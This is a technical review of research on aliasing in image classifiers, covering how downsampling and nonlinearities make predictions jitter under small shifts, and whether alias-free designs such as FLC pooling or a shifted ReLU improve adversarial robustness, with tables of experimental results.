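Taking every second value of the row 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 gives the candidates 3, 4, 5, 2 and 1, 1, 9, 6. Their sums of squares are 54 and 119, and the method keeps the candidate with the larger sum, 1, 1, 9, 6. A circular shift by one pixel changes the row to 6, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, and the candidates become 6, 1, 1, 9 and 3, 4, 5, 2. The method now keeps 6, 1, 1, 9, the same four values rotated by one place. An ordinary stride always keeps the candidate that starts at the first pixel, so it would have switched from 3, 4, 5, 2 to 6, 1, 1, 9.

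An image has four candidate grids instead of two. The chosen values are identical up to a shift and remain so after a ReLU, so a network that averages its final feature maps gives exactly the same answer for the shifted image. On ImageNet, this method raised a ResNet-18's consistency under circular shifts from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The design guarantees this consistency even before training.

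Chaman and Dokmanić's network also stayed 100% consistent when they turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down. Consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2% for a network with blurring, and from 97.8% to 84.9% for one trained on shifted images.

The kept values can still contain false coarse patterns, since nothing filters them out. Aliasing alone therefore doesn't cause jitter under whole-pixel shifts. The network must also sample at fixed positions, which makes the false patterns change when the image moves.

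Adaptive sampling barely helps with half-pixel shifts, because they produce values that were not on any of the four grids before the shift. In the ConvNeXt experiments, it gave practically 100% consistency for whole-pixel shifts but only 93.2% for half-pixel shifts, compared with the baseline's 92.0%. This is a serious limitation because real cameras rarely move by whole pixels.

### An alias-free transformer

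Michaeli and Soudry extended the alias-free approach to vision transformers in October 2025. Transformers mix information between positions through attention. Standard attention computes a table with an entry for every pair of patches, then applies a softmax, another nonlinearity that can cause aliasing. They started from XCiT, whose attention table has an entry for every pair of channels instead. The network computes each entry by multiplying two channels position by position and summing the products over the whole image. A shift moves both channels together, so the sum stays the same. This holds even for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, provided neither channel contains detail too fine for the grid.

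They then replaced the remaining parts that depend on the grid. They cut the image into patches using several small strides with filters, added upsampling around the nonlinearities, and stopped giving the network the absolute position of each patch. They kept XCiT's usual smooth nonlinearity, which leaves a little aliasing, because polynomials lowered the accuracy of the small Nano version from 70.4% to 65.8%.

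Each worst-case column below covers 169 circular shifts. The whole-pixel grid extends six pixels in every direction and the half-pixel grid extends only three, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel | Consistency, half-pixel | Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
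| with adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| with adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

For XCiT-Small, removing most of the aliasing eliminated about 94% of the label changes under half-pixel shifts, with almost no loss of accuracy. Worst-case accuracy rose by nearly ten points. Adaptive sampling also does fairly well in the last column, but this test is easier for it. Its prediction doesn't change when the image moves by whole pixels, so the 169 half-pixel shifts include only four distinct cases. On a grid of finer fractions, the ConvNeXt with adaptive sampling scored slightly below its baseline (76.3% against 77.8%).

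The main drawback is training time. XCiT-Small took 69 hours to train, 98 hours with adaptive sampling and 487 hours in its alias-free form, about seven times as long as the original. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the slowdown to the filters, which convert the feature maps into waves and back. Alias-free models were also less accurate than the originals when trained from scratch on some smaller datasets. On CIFAR-100, for example, the alias-free XCiT-Small reached 83.4%, compared with 85.3% for the original.

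### What comes in at the edge

The guarantees above apply to circular shifts, but a realistic shift brings in new content at one edge. Shifman and Weiss measured how much this matters, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed in view in every crop. They moved the crop by up to a given number of pixels and checked whether any position changed the model's output.

The researchers defined "output" in two ways, as the label and as the nearest match. To find the nearest match, they compared the model's representation of the picture, which is a list of numbers, with those of about 1,300 other pictures of the same class and chose the most similar. The table shows the share of photographs for which at least one shift changed the output. OpenCLIP is a model trained on two billion captioned pictures.

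| Model | Label changes, 1 pixel | Label changes, up to 9 pixels | Match changes, 1 pixel | Match changes, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 30% | 54% | 90% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 10% | 25% | 41% | 79% |
| OpenCLIP | 15% | 35% | 43% | 78% |
| DINOv2 | 7% | 16% | 38% | 73% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 3% | 12% | 10% | 45% |

Training on huge datasets has not stopped jitter. The alias-free network, whose output never changes under a circular shift, did much better than the others, but its match still changed for about 10% of photographs after a one-pixel shift.

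The nearest match is a strict test, since pictures of the same class can be almost equally similar and a tiny change may swap two of them. Predicted labels changed less often, but the alias-free network still changed its label on 12% of photographs when the crop could move by up to nine pixels.

The alias-free version had about a quarter as many label failures as ConvNeXt-Tiny for one-pixel shifts and half as many for nine-pixel shifts. This fits the idea that edge content becomes the main cause of failures as shifts get larger. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aliasing, because the standard ConvNeXt pads its feature maps with zeros while the alias-free one wraps them round. Michaeli and colleagues found that the zero-padded version was the weakest under realistic shifts. When they used a baseline that also wrapped its maps round, the alias-free network's worst-case accuracy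 for shifts of up to ten pixels was at most 2.9 points higher.

Sampling theory can't close the remaining gap because a realistic shift brings new content into the picture. The sampling theorem covers only the content that moved, so it sets no limit on how a network responds to what is new. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, a realistic shift by one pixel to the side differs from a circular one in a single column, or 672 of 150,528 values. If the new values typically differ from those they replace by a quarter of the range from black to white, the L2 length of the difference is 0.25 · √672 ≈ 6.5, several times the length of the one-step attacks that nearly always fooled ResNet-50.

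Chaman and Dokmanić note that each layer also amplifies small differences at the border and spreads them further into the picture, so a network can lose its invariance even without downsampling. Their ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling had 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 under circular shifts. When they instead padded the pictures with black and moved a crop, its consistency was 95.1%, compared with 90.8% for the ordinary network, so adaptive sampling removed a little under half of the jitter in that test. The sharp filters of alias-free networks may spread border changes particularly far, because their response to one changed pixel fades only in inverse proportion to distance.

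No design could guarantee a constant label for every realistic shift, since the object may leave the frame. Michaeli and colleagues also point out cases where the edge of the image makes no difference. A retinal scan on a uniform black background looks the same whether the shift is circular or realistic, and the image from a panoramic camera wraps round.

The remaining jitter is relevant to the common-cause argument in a way that aliasing isn't. Once a network no longer depends on the grid, a one-pixel shift is equivalent to changing the values in a strip of pixels. Whether the label changes depends on how strongly the network responds to those new values and how close the image is to the decision boundary. Both factors also matter in an adversarial attack, although in a shift nobody chooses the new values to fool the network.

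### Models that answer questions about pictures

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested larger models in November 2025. They shifted each picture left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels pushed off one edge around to the other, and counted how many questions got a different answer after at least one of the eight shifts. On NaturalBench, a collection of simple questions about ordinary photographs, between 11% and 24% of questions did so for five open models. On the first 560 pictures, the figure was 19% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A typical single shift changed between 4% and 8% of the answers.

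Pictures containing text were no safer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share was 17% on scanned documents and 25% on questions about text in photographs.

These figures show that jitter persisted in capable models, but not that aliasing caused it. A circular shift moves a strip up to 16 pixels wide to the opposite side of the image, where it creates a false edge that a model without wrap-round processing may react to. The GPT-4o version also dates from May 2024, several generations behind current models. Shifman and Weiss attribute the repeated rise and fall of DINOv2's probabilities to the way the model cuts a picture into separate patches. Confirming this would require retraining such a model without aliasing, which none of these studies did.

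*What DINO saw* (2026) found that shifts had less effect on the same model. It used DINOv2's features to label which object each pixel belongs to, and scored the labels by their overlap with the correct regions. Shifting the images circularly lowered the average score only from 0.762 to 0.760. But an average can hide a lot of jitter, because images that score worse after a shift cancel out those that score better.

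## Experiments: does removing aliasing stop attacks?

Adversarially trained networks alias less than ordinary ones. Grabinski (2025), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, reports measurements of this, first published with colleagues in 2022. For each strided layer, the measure compares two versions of the output. One is the actual output, which keeps every second position. For the other, the layer runs without its stride, and the calculation then deletes every frequency that the coarser grid can't represent. A Fourier transform splits both versions into their frequencies, and the measure is the total difference, averaged over the layer's K feature maps:

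AM = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖Gₖ − G′ₖ‖₁

Here Gₖ is the transform of the alias-free version and G′ₖ that of the actual one. If nothing aliases, AM is zero.

The table gives results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the aliasing in the network's second layer, on the measure's own scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 0.0% | 12.12 |
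| On one-step attacks, all 200 epochs | 90.9% | 7.1% | 9.31 |
| On one-step attacks, stopped early | 80.2% | 39.8% | 6.14 |
| On PGD attacks | 85.1% | 56.4% | 6.30 |

The pattern comes almost entirely from the gap between robust and non-robust networks, and it disappears within the robust group. Another adversarially trained network had the least aliasing of all, 3.99, but its accuracy under PGD was 46.7%, well below that of the PGD-trained network in the table. In the fourth layer, robust and ordinary networks hardly differed.

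The measure also depends on the scale of the features. Halving one layer's output and doubling the next layer's weights leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged but halves the measured aliasing in the earlier layer. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from smaller feature values rather than cleaner sampling.

Grabinski's tests on handwritten digits weaken the link further. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, an ordinary network with strided convolutions had an aliasing score of 8.91 and a robust accuracy of 0%. A network with average pooling, trained on one-step attacks, had almost twice as much aliasing (16.75) but a robust accuracy of 55.9%, though this varied a lot between runs. A fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit reads all the pixels, also had a robust accuracy of 0%, so attacks can work without strides. Attacks on it were blocky and concentrated on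 the digit, whereas attacks on the convolutional network were fine-grained and covered the whole picture, so strides may influence what an attack looks like.

Aliasing might make networks vulnerable, but its correlation with vulnerability could also be a by-product of adversarial training. This training penalises a network for reacting to faint, fine patterns, so the network learns to suppress them, which would also reduce aliasing. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments that change the aliasing directly.

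### Filters and a shifted ReLU

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did this with four changes to the network, followed by ordinary training:

1. They filter around each ReLU to limit the aliasing from the new frequencies it creates. For typical inputs, a polynomial of degree four matches the ReLU with a mean squared error below 1%, and such a polynomial raises the highest frequency at most fourfold. They therefore double the resolution of the grid and blur away roughly the upper half of the frequencies, which leaves enough room for most of the new ones. They prove that the remaining aliasing error is at most twice the error of the polynomial approximation.
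2. They blur before every stride.
3. They blur before max-pooling, take the maximum at every position, then blur again before keeping every second result.
4. They shift the ReLU so that it sets fewer values to zero.

The shifted version, which they call the quantile-adjusted ReLU, is

QReLU(z) = max(z + max(−z_q, 0), 0),

where z_q is the value that 40% of the values in the feature map fall below. For the values −4, −3, −2, −1, 1 and 5, z_q is −2. An ordinary ReLU returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 5, so the first four values become indistinguishable. The shifted one first adds 2 to everything and returns 0, 0, 0, 1, 3 and 7, which preserves the differences among the last four. The reasoning is that a ReLU acts like irregular sampling, since it keeps some positions and discards others, so keeping more of them limits how much it can distort the signal.

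The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. The paper labels its L2 budgets 2, 4 and 8, and the last column uses the largest.

| Network | Clean | L∞ 2/255 | L∞ 4/255 | L∞ 8/255 | Largest L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Blur on the input only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| All four changes | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
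| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 22.3% |
| Adversarial training, first two blocks anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% | 38.3% |

Interpolating between the columns gives the L∞ budget at which each network loses half its clean accuracy: about 1.1 brightness levels for the ordinary network, 1.5 with a blur on the input, 3.0 with all four changes and 8.0 with adversarial training. The typical margin is therefore two to three times as large for the anti-aliased network as for the ordinary one, and about seven times as large with adversarial training.

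The changes reduced clean accuracy more on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-pixel photographs, where it fell from 66.6% to 48.5%. Accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 4.0% to 21.8%, compared with 45.4% for adversarial training. Blurring only the input raised accuracy under attack to just 4.2%.

The last two rows of the table fit the earlier calculation that removing aliasing should help more against L2 attacks than against L∞ attacks. Anti-aliasing added 16 points under the largest L2 budget and subtracted almost 3 under the L∞ budget of 8/255. But the difference could also arise because the adversarial training used L∞ attacks, which left more room for improvement against L2 attacks.

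### What else the shifted ReLU does

On VGG-11, a smaller network, the blurring changes worked about as well alone as with the shifted ReLU. On the ResNet-50 they worked much worse alone, so the 61.7% in the table depends on the shifted ReLU, which does more than reduce aliasing.

When z_q is negative, the formula simplifies to max(z − z_q, 0). If an attacker raises every value in a feature map by the same amount, z_q rises by that amount too, and the output doesn't change as long as z_q stays below zero. An ordinary ReLU would pass the change on, and blurring doesn't stop it either, as in the alternating-pattern example. The shifted ReLU therefore blocks a kind of attack that doesn't involve sampling.

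It also makes the network closer to linear, since about 60% of the values in each feature map change only by a shift common to all of them. Changes to activations that aren't aimed at aliasing can also raise robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that amplifying and attenuating activations added 4.99 points to an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under a combination of attacks.

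Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba found that combining the blurring with the shifted ReLU usually gained at least as much as the sum of their separate gains. This doesn't mean that both correct the same fault. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) reports a more-than-additive gain from adding random noise and filtering the picture, and shows mathematically that the two work through distinct mechanisms.

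### Were the attacks strong enough?

The experiments used the one-step attack and 20-step PGD, but not AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that PGD is a fair test because every part of their network is differentiable and behaves the same way in training and testing. They also say the network couldn't have learned if its gradients were useless.

That is weaker than it sounds, because a network can train well and still have gradients that mislead some attacks. One ordinary differentiable network, described below, classifies 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack and none under AutoAttack. The shifted ReLU could plausibly cause similar trouble for PGD, because z_q depends on only one or two positions in the feature map. These positions can change between attack steps, so a direction that looked good at one step may be poor at the next.

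In some of the L2 results, accuracy also falls suspiciously little as the attack budget grows. On TinyImageNet, the ResNet-50 with both adversarial training and anti-aliasing had a clean accuracy of 57.0%. At the largest L2 budget, it still scored 54.4% under the one-step attack and 47.1% under PGD, compared with 26.3% under PGD for adversarial training alone. The paper describes the L2 attacks as ones that "appear completely beaten". An attacker with a large enough budget can replace the whole picture, so accuracy must eventually reach zero. The tests stop long before that point, and they can't distinguish a robust network from an attack that got stuck. A stronger attack could only lower these figures, so the gains in the table may be too large.

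### Cutting frequencies exactly

A blur with a few weights only weakens the frequencies that would alias. FLC pooling, introduced in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022), removes them completely. It takes the Fourier transform of a feature map, keeps only the frequencies below a quarter of a cycle per position along each axis, and transforms these back onto a grid half as wide and half as high. This step cannot alias, although the ReLUs elsewhere in the network still do.

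With ordinary training, this hardly made the network more robust. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 7.2% to 10.0% at an L∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and from 6.7% to 11.3% at the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Yet the same change raised this type of network's consistency under shifts from 86.5% to 94.5%. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliasing alone won't make a network robust, and they attribute the remaining weakness to the very large number of dimensions in the space where its decision boundaries lie.

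In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) refined the method. Cutting off frequencies abruptly leaves ripples around edges, so their version, ASAP, fades them out before the cut. They tested both methods on ImageNet, again with ordinary training. The attacks in the table have an L∞ budget of 1/255, and APGD is the adaptive version of PGD used in AutoAttack. The corrupted images simulate bad weather, poor lighting and camera faults.

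| ResNet-50 with | Clean | Corrupted pictures | One-step attack | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary downsampling | 75.9% | 40.8% | 36.0% | 0.07% |
| FLC pooling | 77.1% | 50.5% | 59.1% | 0.53% |
| ASAP | 77.1% | 50.8% | 57.7% | 0.67% |

FLC pooling prevents more than a third of one-step attacks, but almost none of this advantage remains under APGD, even at a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. The gain on corrupted pictures is large, but part of it may come from differences in training. The ordinary network came pretrained from the PyTorch library, while the researchers trained the other two themselves.

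The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer because the same team trained every network, five times each. FLC pooling raised accuracy under APGD for two of the four designs and lowered it for the other two, by about three points at most. ASAP raised accuracy for three designs and lowered it slightly for one.

### The sudden failure of one-step training

Alias-free pooling makes a much bigger difference when the network trains on one-step attacks. This kind of adversarial training takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero during training while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high.

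Grabinski found that the aliasing measure jumps at about the same time as the failure, near epoch 180 in an 18-layer ResNet and between epochs 60 and 70 in a wider network. Attacks on the network shift from mainly low frequencies before the failure to mainly high frequencies after it. In five training runs, a rule that stops training when aliasing exceeds its running median by a third chose the same stopping point as direct tests with PGD. The threshold came from those same five runs, so this isn't an independent test. The rule is useful in practice, but aliasing and the failure may both result from some other cause.

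FLC pooling provides the intervention. The table shows an 18-layer ResNet trained on one-step attacks on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Downsampling | Clean | One-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, training stopped early | 82.9% | 61.7% | 3.8% |
| Zhang's blur | 86.2% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| FLC pooling | 84.8% | 58.3% | 36.7% |

Other methods avoid the failure without changing the pooling and are at least as robust, so the last column doesn't show that aliasing accounts for 37 points of robust accuracy. In the same paper, training on PGD attacks with ordinary downsampling gave 40.4%, against 38.4% for FLC pooling, and the best method reached 49.4%. (The paper labels these figures AutoAttack, but the one for FLC pooling matches its PGD result elsewhere.) *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 43.21% for a fast one-step method from 2020, two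 years before FLC pooling. The advantage of FLC pooling is mostly speed, since an epoch took 34.5 seconds, compared with 115.4 for PGD training.

Repeated runs also suggest that FLC pooling mainly prevents the failure and adds little otherwise. Grabinski and colleagues trained each network three times on one-step attacks. An ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 21.1% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points. With FLC pooling, the average was 32.2% and the standard deviation 0.7 points. Two runs at about 32% and one at almost zero would produce the ordinary network's figures. If that is what happened, FLC pooling gained almost nothing over the runs that didn't fail. In another network design, where all the runs were stable, FLC pooling raised accuracy only from 32.5% to 33.2%.

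Removing aliasing also does not always prevent the failure. FLC pooling downsampled without aliasing in every run on a wide ResNet, but it averaged 29.7% with a standard deviation of 11.8, which would fit two runs at 38% and one at 13%. ASAP was stable on the same network, at 37.6%.

The best evidence for a separate benefit comes from CIFAR-100, where no network failed in this way and FLC pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.1% to 15.4%.

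AutoAttack produced fine patterns when attacking the network with ordinary downsampling, but changed the broad structure of the picture when attacking the one with FLC pooling. Removing aliasing rules out some attacks, but the coarse ones that remain still fool the network on more than half of the pictures it otherwise gets right.

Members of the same group later extended the idea to networks that repair pictures. In *Beware of Aliases*, Agnihotri, Grabinski and colleagues (2024) report that alias-free paths make networks for removing blur or rain more robust, but slightly reduce the quality of the repaired pictures. In these networks, aliasing can appear directly as a grid pattern in the output. A classifier returns only a label, so aliasing has to persist through many more layers to affect the result.

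### How much of the vulnerability is aliasing?

A network can reach record robustness without alias-free pooling. In July 2026, the top model on *VanillaBench*'s CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 was an adversarially trained wide ResNet, which downsamples with ordinary strides. Its accuracy was 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with an average of 53.4% under attack across all 98 models on the leaderboard.

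Grabinski's thesis still presents aliasing as one of the main factors behind the vulnerability of convolutional networks. The results for FLC pooling with ordinary training don't support this, at least for aliasing in the strides. On CIFAR-10, PGD at 1/255 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 88 points and lowered the accuracy of the network with alias-free pooling by 85. On ImageNet, removing this aliasing protected fewer than one image in a hundred.

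Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's results are consistent with a larger role for aliasing, but mainly for very small perturbations. At 2/255, their four changes cut the accuracy lost to attacks from 82 points to 26. At 8/255, they cut it only from 94 to 82, and about half of that reduction is due to lower clean accuracy, which leaves less accuracy to lose.

Part of the difference between the two sets of experiments could be real, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also filter around the ReLUs, whereas FLC pooling doesn't remove the aliasing that ReLUs cause. The rest could come from the shifted ReLU, the loss of fine detail or weak attacks. Running AutoAttack on an ordinarily trained network without aliasing in its strides or nonlinearities, such as the alias-free ConvNeXt, would rule out the shifted ReLU and weak attacks as explanations. The control network suggested earlier, which blurs equally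 but still aliases, would show how much the loss of detail contributes. On current evidence, aliasing accounts for very little of the vulnerability at the usual perturbation sizes.

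## Experiments in which the two failures come apart

Alias-free pooling made networks much more stable under shifts but barely more resistant to attack. In other experiments, the network that was more stable under shifts was also easier to attack. The simplest of these has only two training images, a white dot on a grey background and a black dot in the same place. Each image has d pixels, with grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1.

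A linear classifier multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the dot never moves, the classifier can put all its weight on the dot's pixel, so the total is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. With the threshold halfway between these totals, each picture's margin is 1, however many grey pixels surround the dot.

Singla, Ge, Basri and Jacobs prove in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that the gap shrinks to 2/√d if the classifier must also give a picture the same label after any circular shift.

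### Why only average brightness is left

Let w be the list of weights, scaled to length 1, and let xˢ be the picture x shifted by s pixels. Over all d shifts, every pixel meets every weight exactly once, so the average total is

(1/d) · Σₛ w·xˢ = (Σᵢ wᵢ) · (Σᵢ xᵢ) / d.

If every shift of the white-dot picture x scores above the threshold and every shift of the black-dot picture y scores below it, then the average score over all shifts is also above the threshold for x and below it for y. This average depends on the picture only through the sum of its pixels, so a linear classifier whose decision doesn't change when a picture is shifted can separate two pictures only by their average brightness.

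The size of the gap follows from the same averages. The lowest-scoring shift of x is at or below the average for x, and the highest-scoring shift of y is at or above the average for y. The gap is therefore at most (Σᵢ wᵢ)(Σᵢ xᵢ − Σᵢ yᵢ)/d. Weights with a total length of 1 can add up to at most √d, which happens when they all equal 1/√d. The largest possible gap is then

(Σᵢ xᵢ − Σᵢ yᵢ) / √d.

The pixels of the two dot pictures sum to 1 and −1, so the gap is 2/√d and the margin is 1/√d. For a greyscale picture 224 pixels on a side, the margin falls from 1 to about 0.0045. An attacker can reach the boundary by darkening every pixel by 0.00002, which leaves the white dot visibly white.

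Singla and colleagues prove that some nonlinear networks also behave this way here. Their proof covers infinitely wide two-layer convolutional networks that have no bias terms and average over all positions at the end. After training on a picture and its negative, such a network puts its boundary where the pixels add up to zero. An infinitely wide fully connected network puts it halfway between the two pictures, which is the safest place. Trained networks of ordinary width behaved similarly. Attacking the fully connected network took a change of length about 1, which turned the picture plain grey, while a change of only about 1/√d was enough for the convolutional network and left the picture looking like the original.

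Shift invariance doesn't force this outcome. A classifier could find the brightest and darkest pixels and answer "white dot" if the brightest is further from grey. No circular shift would change its answer. The smallest successful attack on the white dot dims it to 0.5 and darkens another pixel to −0.5, a change of length 0.71 for a picture of any size. A classifier can therefore be both perfectly steady and hard to attack on this task, but a network that averages over positions doesn't learn to be both.

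### Digits with more and more padding

Singla and colleagues then trained networks on handwritten digits. Each network had a single convolutional layer with 1,000 filters as large as the image (28 pixels on a side). Without padding, such a filter fits in only one position, which makes the network fully connected. Circular padding adds pixels copied from the opposite side of the image, so the filter can slide to more positions. This makes the network less sensitive to where the digit is without changing the number of learned weights in the filters.

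| Padding, pixels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% | 21.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 71.5% | 97.8% |

Padding of up to about 12 pixels made little difference to consistency, but padding beyond that raised it steeply. The more consistent networks were less robust to PGD attacks with either kind of budget. This is the paper's best-controlled comparison on real images, but more padding also means averaging over more positions, and the averaging may be what reduces robustness.

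A fully connected network changes its answer when a digit moves because nothing in its design links the digit's old position to the new one, not because of strides. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that steady predictions generally protect a network from attack, but it doesn't test aliasing.

Comparisons between standard designs support the same conclusion, but they are much weaker evidence. On ImageNet, AlexNet had a consistency of 78%, against more than 85% for the other convolutional networks, and kept more of its accuracy as the attack grew stronger. Two vision transformers with consistencies of 78% and 84% were much more robust than two ResNets at 87% and 88%. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network had consistencies of 35% and 29%, against more than 75% for the ResNets, and their accuracy fell more slowly under attack.

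These networks differ in many other ways. On CIFAR-10, for example, the two inconsistent networks were also less accurate on clean pictures. Singla and colleagues considered one rival explanation, batch normalisation, a common network component that earlier work had blamed for vulnerability. VGG networks without it were still less robust than AlexNet, so it can't fully explain the difference. They only conjecture that the transformers' robustness is linked to their lower consistency. All these tests used PGD with just ten steps, so a stronger attack could change the gaps.

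### Waves reverse the result

The same paper describes a case where the shift-invariant network is harder to attack. Singla and colleagues made two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each and trained a fully connected network and a shift-invariant one on both.

In one dataset, each class consists of n mutually orthogonal random signals. The shifted copies of even one such signal span all 2,000 dimensions. The other dataset consists of sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. A shifted wave is a combination of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so shifting adds no new dimensions.

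The table gives the average L2 length of a successful attack.

| Signals and network | 50 signals per class | 100 signals per class | 200 signals per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Shift invariance shrank the perturbation in a successful attack by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 on the random signals, but at least doubled its size on the waves. Every wave averages to zero, so by the theorem above, no linear classifier that ignores shifts could separate the two classes. The shift-invariant network must have found a nonlinear rule, which was more robust than the rule used by the network without shift invariance. The theorem therefore doesn't reliably predict the robustness of networks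 that can use more than average brightness.

The researchers used a third dataset to test whether the number of dimensions or the gap between classes matters more. They added a component of size p that all members of a class share, which widens the gap without reducing the number of dimensions, and trained only fully connected networks. Going from 50 to 200 signals per class cut the average attack length from 0.106 to 0.060 with p = 0, but only from 0.181 to 0.170 with p = 0.3. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance hurts when the shifted copies bring the two classes closer together. If so, its effect depends on the task, and neither a positive nor a negative link between jitter and vulnerability should hold for every task.

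### Training on rotated and shifted pictures

Training can also make a network steadier. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained networks on pictures that were randomly rotated, shifted or both, with a wider range of movement for each successive network. As the range widened, the networks kept their labels under larger movements, but PGD changed their labels more easily. With a budget of 2/255, it changed more than half of the labels from a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures at all angles. The average distance to the decision boundary also shrank. Conversely, adversarial training with larger budgets made networks less steady under rotations and shifts.

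The table shows the results of combining the two kinds of training. "Rotated" is the accuracy on pictures turned by a random angle, and the attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Training of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Rotated | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotated pictures | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Attacked pictures | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Pictures both rotated and attacked | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
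| Rotated pictures, then both together with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 12 points and clean accuracy by 25. Robust accuracy is 60% of clean accuracy with rotations and 56% without them, so most of the loss seems to come from a harder task, not from any special weakness to attack. The trade-off isn't fixed. In the last row, raising the angles and the budget in stages, after a first round of training on rotated pictures, improved all three figures over training on everything at once.

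Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial task. One value in each example agrees with the label with probability p. The other d values carry only a faint signal, a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses of size 2/√d, buried in noise with a standard deviation of 1. The pattern has opposite signs in the two classes, and a "movement" shifts it round in a circle. If a classifier is right on moved examples with probability 1 − η, its robust accuracy is at most

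1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p.

With p = 0.6 and 95% accuracy on moved examples, that is at most 37%. In the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, the attacker's L∞ budget is at most 4/√d, which is just enough to turn the faint pattern of one class into a moved version of the other class's pattern.

But the attacker could also produce the other class's pattern without moving it. The same reasoning therefore limits any classifier that is accurate on unmoved examples, and the proof adapts an earlier one about ordinary accuracy. The proof describes the downside of relying on many faint signals more than the downside of keeping predictions steady.

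The experiments also go far beyond one-pixel shifts, turning pictures upside down and moving them by up to half their width. They are evidence against a general rule that steadier networks resist pixel attacks better. Steadiness does help against attackers who can only move the picture. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that networks whose features turn with the picture were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

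### Inserted pixels: an apparent conflict

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, spread out the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures and filled the gaps with rows and columns of a constant value, which they describe as breaking translational symmetry. In the main experiment, only one pixel in 25 came from the original picture. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, while its average accuracy under five attacks at 8/255 fell from 0.06% to 0.00%. The fall under attack is the opposite of what might be expected from breaking the symmetry if shift invariance weakens a network.

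That fall is too small to interpret, because the ordinary network's accuracy was already almost zero. The attacks also weren't equally strong. The attacker could change the inserted pixels too, so it could alter 25 times as many values in the enlarged picture, each by up to the same amount.

Resetting the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack returned average accuracy to 81.87%, which shows that the attacks had worked mainly through those pixels. This doesn't show that the network is robust, because the attacker didn't know about the reset, and one who did could have used the whole budget on the original pixels. Bai and colleagues present the reset as a way to study the network and don't claim that it is unbeatable.

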